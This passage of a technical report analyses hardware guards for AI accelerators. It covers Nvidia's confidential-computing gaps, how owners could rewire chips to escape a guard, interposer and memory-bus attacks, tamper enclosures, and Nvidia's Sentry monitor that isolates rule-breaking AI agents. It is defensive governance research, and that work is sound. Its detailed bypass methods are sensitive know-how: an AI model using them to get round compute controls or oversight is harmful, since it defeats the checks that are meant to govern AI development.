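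The H100 can also block unencrypted access. When confidential computing is on, a hardware firewall blocks the host from the protected part of the accelerator's memory, which is most of it, and from nearly all the control registers. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register locations from the host. About 333,000 of them (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error code with the mode off, but only 1,042 did with it on. A paired accelerator would need a similar barrier to reject an ungoverned host, so Nvidia wouldn't have to design one from scratch.

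The protection has gaps. The driver encrypts its commands to the control processor, but not the markers that show which command comes next. Someone who controls the host could change these markers to make the accelerator skip, repeat or reorder commands. The security processor can decrypt but can't encrypt, so it sends its "task finished" signals unprotected. Gu and colleagues reported these problems to Nvidia. They would matter more if the accelerator had a guard, because the owner might make the accelerator skip a command that the guard had already logged.

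### What confidential computing costs

Published measurements usually compare a machine's performance with confidential computing on and off. The difference includes the overhead of the bounce buffer and of encrypting the host's memory, so it is a poor measure of the overhead of link encryption alone.

Confidential computing slows a trained model only slightly if the software is well adapted to it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports tests of Qwen3.5-397B, a large language model, on a server with B300 accelerators. The model ran on SGLang, a serving program with special support for confidential computing. Output fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 test settings reached that level, and the average loss was 3.9%. Khan, Asad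 and Grunseid (2026) also found losses of a few percent on B200s when the software was configured correctly.

Other software does much worse. Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, a company that runs all its models under confidential computing, measured servers with eight B300s or eight H200s in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026). With vLLM, a widely used serving program, running without Nvidia's adaptations, the delay between tokens (roughly, words) grew by about 30% when the accelerators were busy and by over 100% when they had few requests. With adapted software, the increase could be as low as 1%.

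Training slowed considerably in all four tests. Each test further trained an existing model, either by adjusting all its weights or by using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

| Model | Accelerators | What the training changed | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s | All weights | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 H200s | Added weights only (LoRA) | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s | All weights | 21.0% |
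| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 B300s | Added weights only (LoRA) | 29.7% |

LoRA loses more performance because each step involves less arithmetic but nearly as much coordination with the host. A large training run with long steps might therefore lose less than in these tests. But such a run would need many servers, and Verma and Drean tested only one server at a time and tested each setting only once.

Their separate measurements of the links are more useful to a guard designer. They compared B300s, which encrypt NVLink traffic, with H200s, which don't. With confidential computing on, the B300s kept 89% of their normal NVLink bandwidth on large transfers, and the H200s kept 94%. If the two generations are otherwise similar, encryption reduces bandwidth by about 5 percentage points. Confidential computing also added a fixed delay to each exchange, 10 to 15 microseconds on the B300s and 9 to 13 on the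 H200s. The H200s had nearly the same delay without encrypting NVLink, so most of the delay must come from something else. Verma and Drean attribute it to setup work in Nvidia's closed firmware.

The delay matters most for small messages. A B300 can send about 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink in one direction, so 1 megabyte takes about 1.1 microseconds. Adding 12 microseconds makes that transfer take about 12 times as long. The same delay adds about 1% to a 1-gigabyte transfer.

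Copying data through the bounce buffer slows PCIe transfers much more. The speed of the usual fast method of copying from the host to a B300 dropped from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, because the host processor has to encrypt the data in software. A simpler method, normally slower, fell only from 19.2 to 15.0. Verma and Drean expect hardware encryption of the link to fix this once Linux and other software support it. The NVLink figures show that dedicated circuits can encrypt a very fast link with a modest loss of speed, so speed is not a strong argument against pairing.

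### How a rewired accelerator would behave

Suppose an owner moves eight B200s from guarded boards to new ones with working PCIe and NVLink connections, and attaches them to an ungoverned host. With confidential computing off, the accelerators exchange unencrypted data with anything connected to them. The owner can turn it off. Gu and colleagues found that the setting can be stored in a rewritable memory chip attached to the accelerator and takes effect at the next reset.

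The owner could also leave confidential computing on. The accelerators destroy their keys at every reset, so keys from before the move wouldn't matter. The accelerators would agree on new keys with the ungoverned host, as would any with on-die encryption that isn't tied to a guard. NVLink encryption would also protect the unguarded cluster from eavesdroppers.

Nvidia's design doesn't prevent this because it assumes that the operator and the customer are different parties. If an operator secretly turned the mode off, the accelerator's signed status report would reveal it, and the customer could withhold the data. An owner who trains a model on rewired accelerators is both operator and customer, so there is no separate party to withhold the data. According to Gu and colleagues, the identity checks also run in one direction, as is usual, with the accelerator proving its identity but not checking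 who is asking.

When confidential computing is on, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the accelerator as ready, which resembles an authorization step. This normally follows a check of the accelerator's identity, but NVIDIA notes that users can also mark it as ready by hand. The driver also runs on the host, which the owner controls.

If the owner turned on confidential computing while a guard was still in place, the guard could no longer read most PCIe data because it would not have the key. It could still read the unencrypted markers and message headers that Gu and colleagues found, which would show roughly how active the accelerator is but not which program it is running. To keep reading the data, the guard could either block the messages that set up the session, so that no keys are agreed, or take part in the key exchange itself.

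### What Nvidia would have to change

An external guard can't decide whether the links open until Nvidia changes the accelerator. Much of the expensive hardware already exists, and most of what is missing concerns who is in control:

| What a paired accelerator needs | What exists now |
|---|---|
| Encryption engines for both links | Yes, from Blackwell onward |
| A barrier against unencrypted access by the host | Yes, but only with confidential computing on |
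| A mode that the owner can't turn off | No, the owner chooses the setting |
| A check that its own guard has approved the session | No, the accelerator only proves its own identity |
| NVLink keys that depend on the guard's approval | No known mechanism |

The first change would be to make the barrier permanent, using a fuse instead of a rewritable setting, and to extend it to NVLink. The debugging interface would also have to stay off. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia disables JTAG, a common chip debugging interface, while the accelerator is in confidential mode, but this does not establish what an owner could do with it in normal mode.

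The accelerator would then have to require its guard's signature on the key exchange before agreeing on a master secret, as in the pairing scheme described earlier. The guard could approve a session without learning the secret, so a cloud customer's data would stay private from the guard.

To enforce rules that depend on the content of the traffic, the guard would need the master secret. It could then derive the same 44 keys and decrypt all or a sample of the traffic with the host. Customers would have to trust the guard with their data, which would conflict with the purpose of confidential computing.

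The same rule would have to apply to NVLink, though less is publicly known about how Blackwell creates its NVLink keys. The guard would have to approve both the host and the specific accelerators that may exchange data. Otherwise, someone could still rewire accelerators into a cluster over NVLink.

Only Nvidia could make these changes, since its accelerators run only firmware it has signed. A firmware update might be enough for some of them. But the control processor's firmware comes with the driver, so an owner could keep using an older version unless the accelerator had been built or configured to reject it. A rule that the owner must not be able to bypass would be much safer in new chips that enforce it from the first time they start.

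### Nvidia's October 2026 design for AI agents

In October 2026, Nvidia presented a design that gives a separate processor control over AI agents, programs that use AI models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes chief executive Jensen Huang as saying that agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField." Rubin accelerators run the models, Vera host processors run the agents' software and tools, and BlueField-4 processors run Sentry, the monitoring and enforcement software.

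NVIDIA places the BlueField-4 on the only path from the agent's server to the model, not on the accelerator's data path. A program on the BlueField-4 terminates the agent's encrypted network connection, reads each request, and forwards only those the operator's rules allow. Another program examines the server's memory for signs of tampering or misbehavior. If an agent breaks the rules, Sentry can isolate it within milliseconds.

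A diagram in NVIDIA (2026) shows the BlueField-4 between the agent software, its tools and the model. The connection to the model is labelled "Tokens", which are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The diagram includes models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the accelerators that run them could belong to another company. The published design does not show the BlueField-4 between a Rubin accelerator and its host, or on NVLink.

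The design therefore has no effect on a rewired accelerator. An owner could train a model on the Rubin accelerators without running any agents, and Sentry would have no requests to inspect.

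## Earlier designs that put a security device in front of a chip

Nvidia's newer accelerators have encryption engines that a future guard could control, but many older accelerators have none. Three research groups have tried to protect accelerators without these engines by placing a separate security device between the accelerator and its host, much like flexHEG's interlock. They wanted to give cloud customers confidential computing, so they treat the data-center operator as the attacker. The operator can open the servers and change the wiring, just like an owner who wants to bypass a guard. All three designs therefore share the interlock's weak point, the wiring between the security device and the accelerator.

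### Three controllers for ordinary accelerators

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) presents a system called HETEE. A small separate computer, the security controller, manages a set of PCIe switches that connect the host to ordinary GPUs. The customer sends a program and data, both encrypted, and the host places them in a queue. The controller decrypts them, runs the job on a GPU using its own copy of the driver, and encrypts the results. The host cannot access the GPU during the job.

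When no confidential job needs the GPU, the controller reconfigures the switches to connect it directly to the host for normal use. The controller clears the GPU at each change, so that one user's data don't reach the next. On an Nvidia Titan X, overwriting the 12 gigabytes of main memory took 44 milliseconds, while cutting the power, the most thorough method, took minutes. A guard could not offer this normal mode, because a direct connection to the host would let the owner of a governed accelerator bypass the guard.

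*Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for data centers that mix newer devices with older ones that have no security of their own. The controller in each rack encrypts its traffic with the rest of the data center but not with the older accelerators. Data from a customer's protected virtual machine arrive encrypted with AES-GCM, and the controller decrypts them with a key for that job. It keeps a table of which accelerators are working on which job, and lets two accelerators behind it exchange unencrypted data through its buffers only if they share a job. It encrypts anything that goes to an accelerator in another rack.

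The most recent design works in an ordinary server. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ccAI*, put a controller between the PCIe bus and a single accelerator. It examines the type, sender, recipient and address of every PCIe packet, and then does one of four things:

- It blocks packets from unauthorized senders.
- It decrypts or encrypts sensitive data, such as model weights, and checks them for changes.
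- It checks less sensitive packets, such as many commands, for changes but leaves them readable.
- It passes on routine packets, such as interrupts, as they are.

A small program in the customer's virtual machine handles the encryption at the other end, so the customer's software and the accelerator's driver need no changes. Wang and colleagues ran the system with three Nvidia GPUs, one Tenstorrent accelerator and one Enflame accelerator, which is good evidence that a single interlock design could work with several makes of accelerator.

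### The wires behind the controller

In all three designs, the accelerator receives unencrypted data. Wang and colleagues say they didn't encrypt the whole PCIe channel because most accelerators, including Nvidia's A100, have no circuits to decrypt the data, and the software that moves data to them is mostly closed and hard to modify. The encryption therefore has to end at the controller, as it does with a guard that encrypts only the outer link.

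Zhu and colleagues warn that an attacker might read the unencrypted traffic inside the server with a PCIe logic analyzer, an instrument that records signals. Dhar and colleagues describe how a physical attacker could bypass the controller by connecting the unprotected devices directly. In the ccAI prototype, the accelerator connects to the controller through a standard PCIe slot, so without further protection, someone could bypass the controller by moving the card to another slot.

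Each group protects the controller and the accelerators with a case. For HETEE, Zhu and colleagues suggest locks, a protective layer such as a wire mesh over the circuits, and a mechanism that destroys the circuits if someone breaks in. Dhar and colleagues propose a container with pressure and vibration sensors that trigger a reset. In ccAI, sensors monitor pressure and temperature inside a sealed chassis. A security module reads them periodically and includes the result in a signed report, so that a customer can check the chassis remotely.

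Most of these reactions would be too weak for a guard. A reset erases the customer's data, and after a bad report the customer knows not to send more. That is enough for a cloud customer, but the accelerators still work afterward. An owner who wants the chips rather than someone else's data could open the case, accept the reset and connect the accelerators to an ungoverned host. Of the reactions in these papers, only self-destruction would prevent this, and only if it also disabled the accelerators. The sensors in ccAI would still be useful to an inspector, provided the owner can't risk getting caught.

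### What the controllers cost in speed and silicon

The published slowdowns are small, but they come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

| Design | How the researchers tested it | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| HETEE | Partial prototype on a programmable chip, with Nvidia GPUs running and training neural networks | 12.34% for running, 9.87% for training, on average |
| Controller by Dhar and colleagues | Chip layout, combined with real and simulated devices running storage, database and image-recognition tasks | 1.5–5% on average, 5.3% at most |
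| ccAI | Working prototype on a programmable chip, with five accelerators running language models | 0.05–5.67% in total response time |

Some results were worse than the averages. Dhar and colleagues note that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition model, had an overhead of more than 2× on HETEE, where the controller handles all the traffic. In ccAI, the wait for the first token of an answer grew by up to 6.13%.

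Wang and colleagues' first version also took about nine times as long to produce an answer, because the software and the controller exchanged messages about every small transfer. Grouping these messages, using the host processor's built-in AES instructions and spreading the encryption over more processor cores together cut the response time by about 89%. Control messages are therefore likely to matter as much as raw encryption speed in a guard design.

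The controller by Dhar and colleagues needs very little silicon. The part that handles data takes up 0.46 square millimeters in a 28-nanometer manufacturing process, which is old by the standards of AI chips. It can process 12.96 gigabytes per second. They calculate that this is enough for up to 2,236 neural processing units (NPUs, a type of AI accelerator) at once, but they didn't run that many. The figure is so high because the image model in question, RetinaNet, works slowly and each NPU needs only 5.41 megabytes of pictures per second:

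2,236 × 5.41 megabytes per second ≈ 12.1 gigabytes per second

For ResNet-34, a faster model, the same method gives 53 to 90 NPUs. In practice, the number of PCIe connections would limit the system to fewer.

An H100 moves far more data than these NPUs. At the full speed of its links, a guard would need this many copies of the circuit:

128 ÷ 12.96 ≈ 10 for PCIe

900 ÷ 12.96 ≈ 70 for NVLink

Seventy copies would occupy about 32 square millimeters, which is practical even in an old process. Moving 900 gigabytes per second into and out of a separate guard chip would probably be harder than encrypting the data. None of the three designs attempts this, since they handle PCIe and network traffic but not NVLink. The ccAI results also come from running trained models, which usually sends much less data over PCIe than training does.

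### Apple's factory-set keys

Apple's built-in fingerprint sensor solves the wiring problem without a sealed case. The sensor sends its data to its paired chip over a serial bus, an ordinary low-speed connection, and through the device's main processor. According to Apple, the sensor and its paired chip use their factory-set key to encrypt the random keys they exchange at the start of a session, then protect the fingerprint data with AES-CCM, another form of authenticated encryption.

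An attacker can cut these wires and attach a different sensor, but the Secure Enclave will reject data from a sensor that doesn't have the factory key. An attacker who records the bus traffic gets only encrypted fingerprints. The design doesn't depend on the wires or the main processor being trustworthy.

Apple also supports sensors in separate peripherals that pair with a Mac's Secure Enclave, so the sensor and the Secure Enclave don't have to be built into the same device.

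A second Apple design ties data to a single chip. Apple (2024) explains that the Secure Enclave generates its own root key during manufacturing and stores it in fuses, and that neither Apple nor its suppliers can obtain a copy. The device's file encryption depends on this key, so the files are unreadable if someone moves the internal storage to another device.

A guard could generate its private key internally in the same way. A shared pairing key is harder to keep secret because two chips must hold it. Either factory equipment sends the key to both chips, or the chips agree on it before anyone can interfere.

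A fingerprint sensor is worth little to a thief if no Secure Enclave accepts it, so only the Secure Enclave needs to do the checking. But an accelerator is valuable on its own, so it has to do the checking itself, while the attacker has physical possession of it and can modify everything around it.

### Encrypted sessions without a trusted key

Many computers contain a security chip called a trusted platform module, or TPM. During startup, the computer sends the TPM a hash of each piece of software before running it. The TPM can keep a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and release it only if the hashes match those of the expected software.

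The TPM is usually a separate chip, and the slow bus connecting it to the processor is a weak point. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Security* describes an interposer, a device on the bus that can read and change messages between the two. One existing interposer takes a couple of seconds to install. It could read the disk key as the TPM releases it, or replace the hash of altered software with the hash of the approved version.

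To counter this, Linux developers added protected sessions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, encrypts secrets on the bus and adds an authentication code to each command. It sets up the session keys using a public key that the TPM generates after each reset. But the kernel shares no secret with the TPM and has no trusted copy of its public key, so it has to request the key over the same bus. The interposer can reply with its own key and pose as the TPM.

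According to the Linux kernel documentation, checking the key against the TPM manufacturer's certificate is too complex to do in the kernel, so the kernel records a hash of the key and leaves the check to a program that starts later. *Decorative Cryptography* (Fenner, 2026) explains why this doesn't work against an attacker who can also change the computer's software. The later program is part of the software that the TPM is supposed to verify. The attacker can replace it with a version that ignores the wrong key, while the interposer gives the TPM the hash of the genuine program. Checking from another computer doesn't help, because that computer can't determine which key the kernel used.

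The weakness here is in key management, not the encryption algorithm. Fenner says encrypted sessions do stop someone who only listens, if they use a TPM key that the computer has good reason to trust. Against an active attacker, cryptography can only "convert a security problem into a key-management problem", and the Linux feature left that key-management problem unsolved.

It was also slow. A message from Sakkinen (2025) quotes Fenner's measurements on a standard TPM. Recording a hash took 4 to 5 milliseconds without a protected session and about 139 milliseconds with one, mainly because the kernel set up a new session for every command. This matters less for a guard, which needs the slow public-key operations only once per session.

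Sakkinen (2025), in *[PATCH] tpm*, turned the feature off by default, starting with Linux 6.18. Sakkinen rejected removing the code and suggested that the feature could instead use a permanent TPM key that the system's owner had reliably identified beforehand. That would be a step toward pairing. Fenner favors building the root of trust, the component whose keys everything else relies on, into the processor. For an accelerator, this would mean putting at least part of the guard on the die.

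### Whether physical access defeats link encryption

Dhar and colleagues assume that the attacker controls every server's startup firmware and chipset, can plug in malicious devices, and can probe the wires and alter traffic. They write that this makes PCIe link encryption and device certificates "untrustworthy". If this were true in general, it would undermine pairing.

The rest of their paper supports a narrower claim. Their own controller relies on AES-GCM to protect data from the same attacker. They say that such channels withstand physical attacks if both ends are inside protected parts of chips or inside the controller. They also say that PCIe's encryption feature, IDE, protects the traffic between a protected virtual machine and a suitable accelerator attached directly to its server. The claim therefore seems to hold only under certain conditions:

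- **The attacker controls one end of the encryption.** If a link is encrypted only as far as the next switch, an attacker who has supplied the switch can read the data there.
- **The attacker's software supplies the keys.** Startup firmware that loads the session keys into both devices can also keep a copy.
- **A certificate is the only check.** An attacker can buy a genuine device with a valid certificate and put it where the customer's device should be.
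- **One end has no key.** This applies to the older accelerators in all three designs.

None of these conditions applies to a properly paired accelerator, because only the accelerator and its own guard ever have the session key. An attacker with access to the wires can still cut the connection. Dhar and colleagues exclude such disruption from their analysis, and cutting the connection doesn't help the owner of a governed accelerator either.

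Pairing works only if the attacker can't extract the guard's key or alter the circuit that keeps the accelerator's links closed. Dhar and colleagues assume something similar about newer devices, whose manufacturers they trust to keep the keys secure. Their physical attacker controls everything around those chips but can't get inside them.

### When a design needs a case

Whether a design needs a case depends mainly on what the protected chip does when someone connects it to the wrong partner.

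| Design | What the attacker can connect | Result | What has to stay intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| HETEE, ccAI and the controller by Dhar and colleagues | An ungoverned host to the accelerator | The accelerator works normally | The case around the controller and accelerators |
| Apple's built-in sensor | A substitute sensor to the Secure Enclave | The Secure Enclave rejects its data | The shared key in both chips |
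| Linux's protected TPM sessions | An interposer between processor and TPM | The kernel may accept the interposer's key | The software that checks the key later |
| Paired accelerator | An ungoverned host to the accelerator | The links stay closed | The guard's private key and the accelerator's link control |

An accelerator that works with any device connected to it needs a case around every wire that could carry unencrypted data. In these designs, the case must enclose the accelerators, the controller and any switches between them. It also has to last as long as the accelerators are worth using. If the owner gets through it once without disabling the accelerators, they are unrestricted from then on.

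When both chips hold keys, only the insides of the chips need physical protection, and the wires between them can stay exposed. But the accelerator's manufacturer has to build in the check, so none of the three research groups could use this approach with existing hardware.

A data center with both older and newer accelerators could combine the two methods. Dhar and colleagues already do something similar, encrypting traffic between containers but not inside them. Older accelerators could share a case with a guard that holds keys for them, while newer ones connect to their own guards over encrypted links. The guards could then exchange data across the data center, but each older accelerator would be only as secure as its case.

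## What an attacker would try next, and what it would cost

If every accelerator in a data center is properly paired and refuses unencrypted traffic, rewiring the board gains the owner nothing. The owner would instead have to attack the keys, the circuits that check them, or the process that issues them.

Petrie and Aarne and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* both list threats to designs of this kind. For paired accelerators, they come down to five classes of attack:

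| What the attacker has to achieve | Main defenses | What one success unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a secret key from the guard or the accelerator | A different key for each pair, circuits that don't leak it, an enclosure | One accelerator, or all that share the secret |
| Alter the accelerator so that it stops checking | Checks in many places on the die, an enclosure | One accelerator, or all of them if the attack uses a software flaw |
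| Get an intact guard to approve forbidden work | Simple guard software, precise rules, approvals that expire | One accelerator, or all of them if their guards have the same flaw |
| Corrupt the issue of keys at the factory | Keys generated inside the guard, several parties to sign each certificate | A production batch or more |
| Reach the accelerator through another interface | The same rule on every interface, or no interface | Every accelerator with that interface |

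The cost of an attack depends largely on whether the owner has to repeat it on every chip, which the last column shows. If so, each chip takes skilled labor and time on expensive equipment. A leaked master key or a software flaw costs almost nothing to reuse.

### Keys and the circuits that check them

A chip has to hold a key in its circuits while using it, so an attacker with a good laboratory may be able to read the key there, or infer it from the chip's timing, power use or radio emissions. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends circuits that behave the same way whatever the key is, and a unique secret for each circuit that needs one, so that extracting one secret doesn't compromise the other circuits.

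Chipmakers often leave customers to defend against attacks of this kind. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* describes an attack on older programmable chips that requires unrestricted access to the back of the silicon and laboratory equipment for finding faults in chips. AMD doesn't consider these chips meant to withstand such access, and it suggests enclosures for customers at higher risk. A guard designer can't rule out this access, because the owner has it from the day the hardware arrives.

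If the accelerator stores only its guard's public key, the guard is the main target. The accelerator still holds session keys while it runs, but those expire.

An attacker could also alter the accelerator to accept messages from anyone, which wouldn't require the keys. This means changing the circuit that checks the guard's signature, or disturbing the chip so that the check gives the wrong answer. According to Petrie and Aarne, designers commonly defend against such disturbances by repeating important steps and comparing the results. A flaw in the accelerator's firmware would be worse than either, because the owner could use it on every chip without opening any of them.

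### Captured guards, factories and forgotten interfaces

An owner who has both the accelerator and the guard may try to make the guard reach a wrong decision without damaging it. The owner might succeed by disguising a forbidden job as a permitted one, or by exploiting a bug in the guard's software. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting several guards from different manufacturers. With three guards, two can outvote the third. If an accelerator needed signatures from two of the three, an attacker would have to defeat two different designs. However, the extra guards add cost and more parts that can fail.

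An attacker who compromised the process of issuing keys could unlock far more chips. A factory employee might copy pairing keys, or someone might steal the authority's signing key and certify fake guards. *Embedded Off-Switches* proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use such a key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Under that proposal, chips would stop working permanently if their key were lost. Keeping encrypted backups in several places would guard against this, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

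A state that helps design or make the guards could plant a weakness in them. It could also plant a means of sabotage. Petrie and Aarne mention subtle errors that would slow a rival's AI development. Inspectors who check random samples against the published design would have to look for both the weakness and the means of sabotage.

The remaining class of attacks uses interfaces other than PCIe and NVLink, such as debugging and management ports. These are slow, but running a trained model doesn't require a fast connection. A port carrying 1 megabyte per second could fill an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory in about 22 hours, and the model's answers are small.

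The accelerator's internal processors need the same scrutiny. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia's GPUs contain 10 to 40 small processors, one of which has full access to everything in the GPU. If an attacker could run unapproved firmware on that processor, the rules on the links might no longer matter.

### The memory attacks of 2025

Three studies in 2025 showed how cheaply an attacker can extract a key when the encryption around it is weak. They concern the memory encryption that confidential computing relies on in Intel and AMD host processors. In each, the researchers put an interposer between the processor and its memory.

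Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which worked on both companies' servers. Its interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. In WireTap, another team extracted the keys used to prove that an Intel processor is running protected software. The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say their attack mainly breaks confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly breaks integrity.

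Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that both attacks were specific to an older server generation with DDR4 memory. The WireTap team then extended its work to newer servers with DDR5 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could do this for under $1,000, where earlier work had put such equipment at around $170,000.

The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produce the same encrypted bits. An observer who sees the bits repeat can gradually work out what they stand for, so the researchers didn't have to break AES. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger protection, which Intel gave up to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

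A link that uses AES-GCM correctly doesn't have this weakness, because the changing counter makes identical packets encrypt differently. Counters are also easier to manage on a link than in memory, because the two ends only have to count packets, while a memory system would have to track a counter for every block it stores.

But the studies do rule out saving a chip by running the guard as a protected program on the host processor. The guard's keys would then pass through ordinary memory modules, where an attacker could reach them with an interposer that costs far less than an accelerator.

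TEE.fail also bypassed Nvidia's attestation, the signed report by which an accelerator proves its identity and settings, without extracting a key from an Nvidia chip. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key to forge the host processor's report, then presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. Two applications passed Nvidia's check while running with no protection.

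Even a genuine report from a guard has to be tied to the machine that presents it. Pairing does this because the guard's signature covers a session key that only the guard's own accelerator can use.

Even a correctly tied attestation report doesn't show who has the machine. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, distinguishes memory encryption, proof of which software is running, and proof of physical custody, and says most discussions confuse them. Intel considers physical interposers out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Some services have responded by accepting only processors they know to be in secure locations, which doesn't help when the data center's owner is the attacker.

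### Enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces when someone opens it. It can be fairly simple, using seals and the cameras that most data centers already have. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years. They concede that some older seals, including ones from the Cold War, can apparently be broken, but think it would be hard to defeat seals on a large share of a data center's accelerators without anyone noticing.

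A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect an attack and respond before the attacker reaches anything important. A typical design has a fine conductive mesh in its walls and continuously measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills into it. Other sensors detect unusual temperatures, voltages, light or radiation, and a battery keeps the whole system running when the power is off.

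Another approach needs no battery because it derives a secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, so damaging the wall destroys the key. But measuring the irregularities may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds.

Even active sensors can be too slow. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes an attack in which a chip's built-in monitor couldn't react in time to erase the data.

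The enclosure has to disable the chip permanently as well as erase data, because erasure alone won't stop an owner who wants the accelerator itself. Petrie and Aarne's options include capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip, antifuses that permanently change its circuits, and a reactive material that burns it.

Because the guard and accelerator are paired, the guard can keep the accelerator's links from opening again by erasing its own private key, which leaves the accelerator undamaged. After a false alarm, the authority could certify a new guard. If each false alarm destroyed an accelerator instead, a cluster of 16,000 would lose 16 a year at a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 accelerators per year. Erasing the key doesn't stop an attacker who alters the accelerator's own checking circuit, so the accelerator needs separate protection.

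The strongest commercial enclosures protect small security devices that encrypt data for banks and similar customers. In April 2025, four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140 certification. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, this level requires a device to stay secure even when someone forces it outside its normal operating range. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

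### Cooling and repairs

Those security devices produce much less heat than an Nvidia B200, which gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure around an accelerator has to let that heat escape without leaving openings that an attacker could fit tools through.

One option is a layer between the chip and its cooler, but it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam, which blocks any straight path inward. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

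Repairs are probably the bigger problem. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days, almost nine a day, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware issues. Some faults require someone to open a server, and tampering could then pass for maintenance.

Larger enclosures are easier to build, since they can follow the standard dimensions of a tray or rack, but they need opening more often. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year, the chance that an enclosure would need opening is

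1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% for 8 accelerators

1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 98% for 72 accelerators

The 5% figure is only an illustration. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, so that an enclosure can stay closed after a few failures. That is easier in an NVL72, where all the accelerators connect through switches, than in Google's grid-like networks, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

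Pairing also helps here. The wires between paired chips can stay exposed, so the enclosures need to cover only the guard and the accelerator package. Technicians could then replace fans, power supplies, cables and network cards without opening an enclosure.

### Moving the check onto the die

The accelerator's checking circuit is a single point of failure if it exists in only one place. The off-switch proposal avoids this by using thousands of security blocks, each of which can stop some simple but essential function, such as routing data one way or another. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

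The blocks take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion ≈ 0.5%

of an H100's transistors. Thousands of precise edits per chip would be a very different job from one. If the attacker had to disable 5,000 blocks and 999 out of 1,000 edits succeeded, the chance of getting through all of them would be

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

This model is rough because a chip with a few broken parts may still be useful. According to the proposal, the most common editing tools cannot resolve the smallest features of current AI chips.

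Copying the same circuit 10,000 times doesn't protect against a mistake in its design, because an attack that exploits the mistake would work on every block. The proposal therefore mixes public-key and shared-key blocks with a third kind that relies on a long list of secret bits instead of cryptography. The authorizer reveals these bits a few at a time.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with flexHEG's enclosed guard. The blocks are redundant but exposed across the whole chip, while a single guard is easier to enclose but is the only part an attacker has to defeat. A design could use both, with blocks in the link circuits that each verify the guard's approval of the session key. An attacker who altered the accelerator would then have to defeat every block. This wouldn't help if the attacker had extracted the guard's private key, since the blocks would accept signatures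 made with it.

In November 2026, AMD announced a different approach for chips that could serve as guards. Its Versal TR line consists of programmable chips for defense, infrastructure, data-center networking and finance. A second die with sensors covers the entire back of the main one, and the chip won't start if someone removes or tampers with the second die (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). PurePC's *AMD Versal TR to adaptacyjne układy SoC z dodatkową strukturą krzemową* (2026) reports that samples will arrive in 2027 and production will start in 2028.

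This technique is aimed at attacks from the back of the silicon, like the one in AMD's bulletin on its older chips. It would be harder to use on an accelerator, because heat normally leaves through the back of the die. A guard processor uses much less power, so the technique suits it better.

### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong these protections must be depends on whether the owner fears discovery. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it expects to avoid being caught, while an overt adversary no longer cares whether it is caught.

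A company under domestic law is normally a covert adversary. Any employee might report the scheme, so few people can know about it, and the company can alter only as many accelerators as it could plausibly report as lost. Companies do attempt such schemes, and Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped the company cheat on emissions tests.

A state that secretly violates a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists, but it would have to hide the work from inspectors and foreign intelligence. If it openly abandons the treaty, it could assign thousands and convert its whole fleet.

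| | Covert adversary | Overt adversary |
|---|---|---|
| What deters or stops it | The risk of discovery | Attacks that fail or cost too much |
| Enclosure it calls for | Tamper-evident | Tamper-responsive |
| Likely number of altered accelerators | A small share of the fleet | As many as possible |
| Main limit on the attack | Secrecy | Money, equipment and time |

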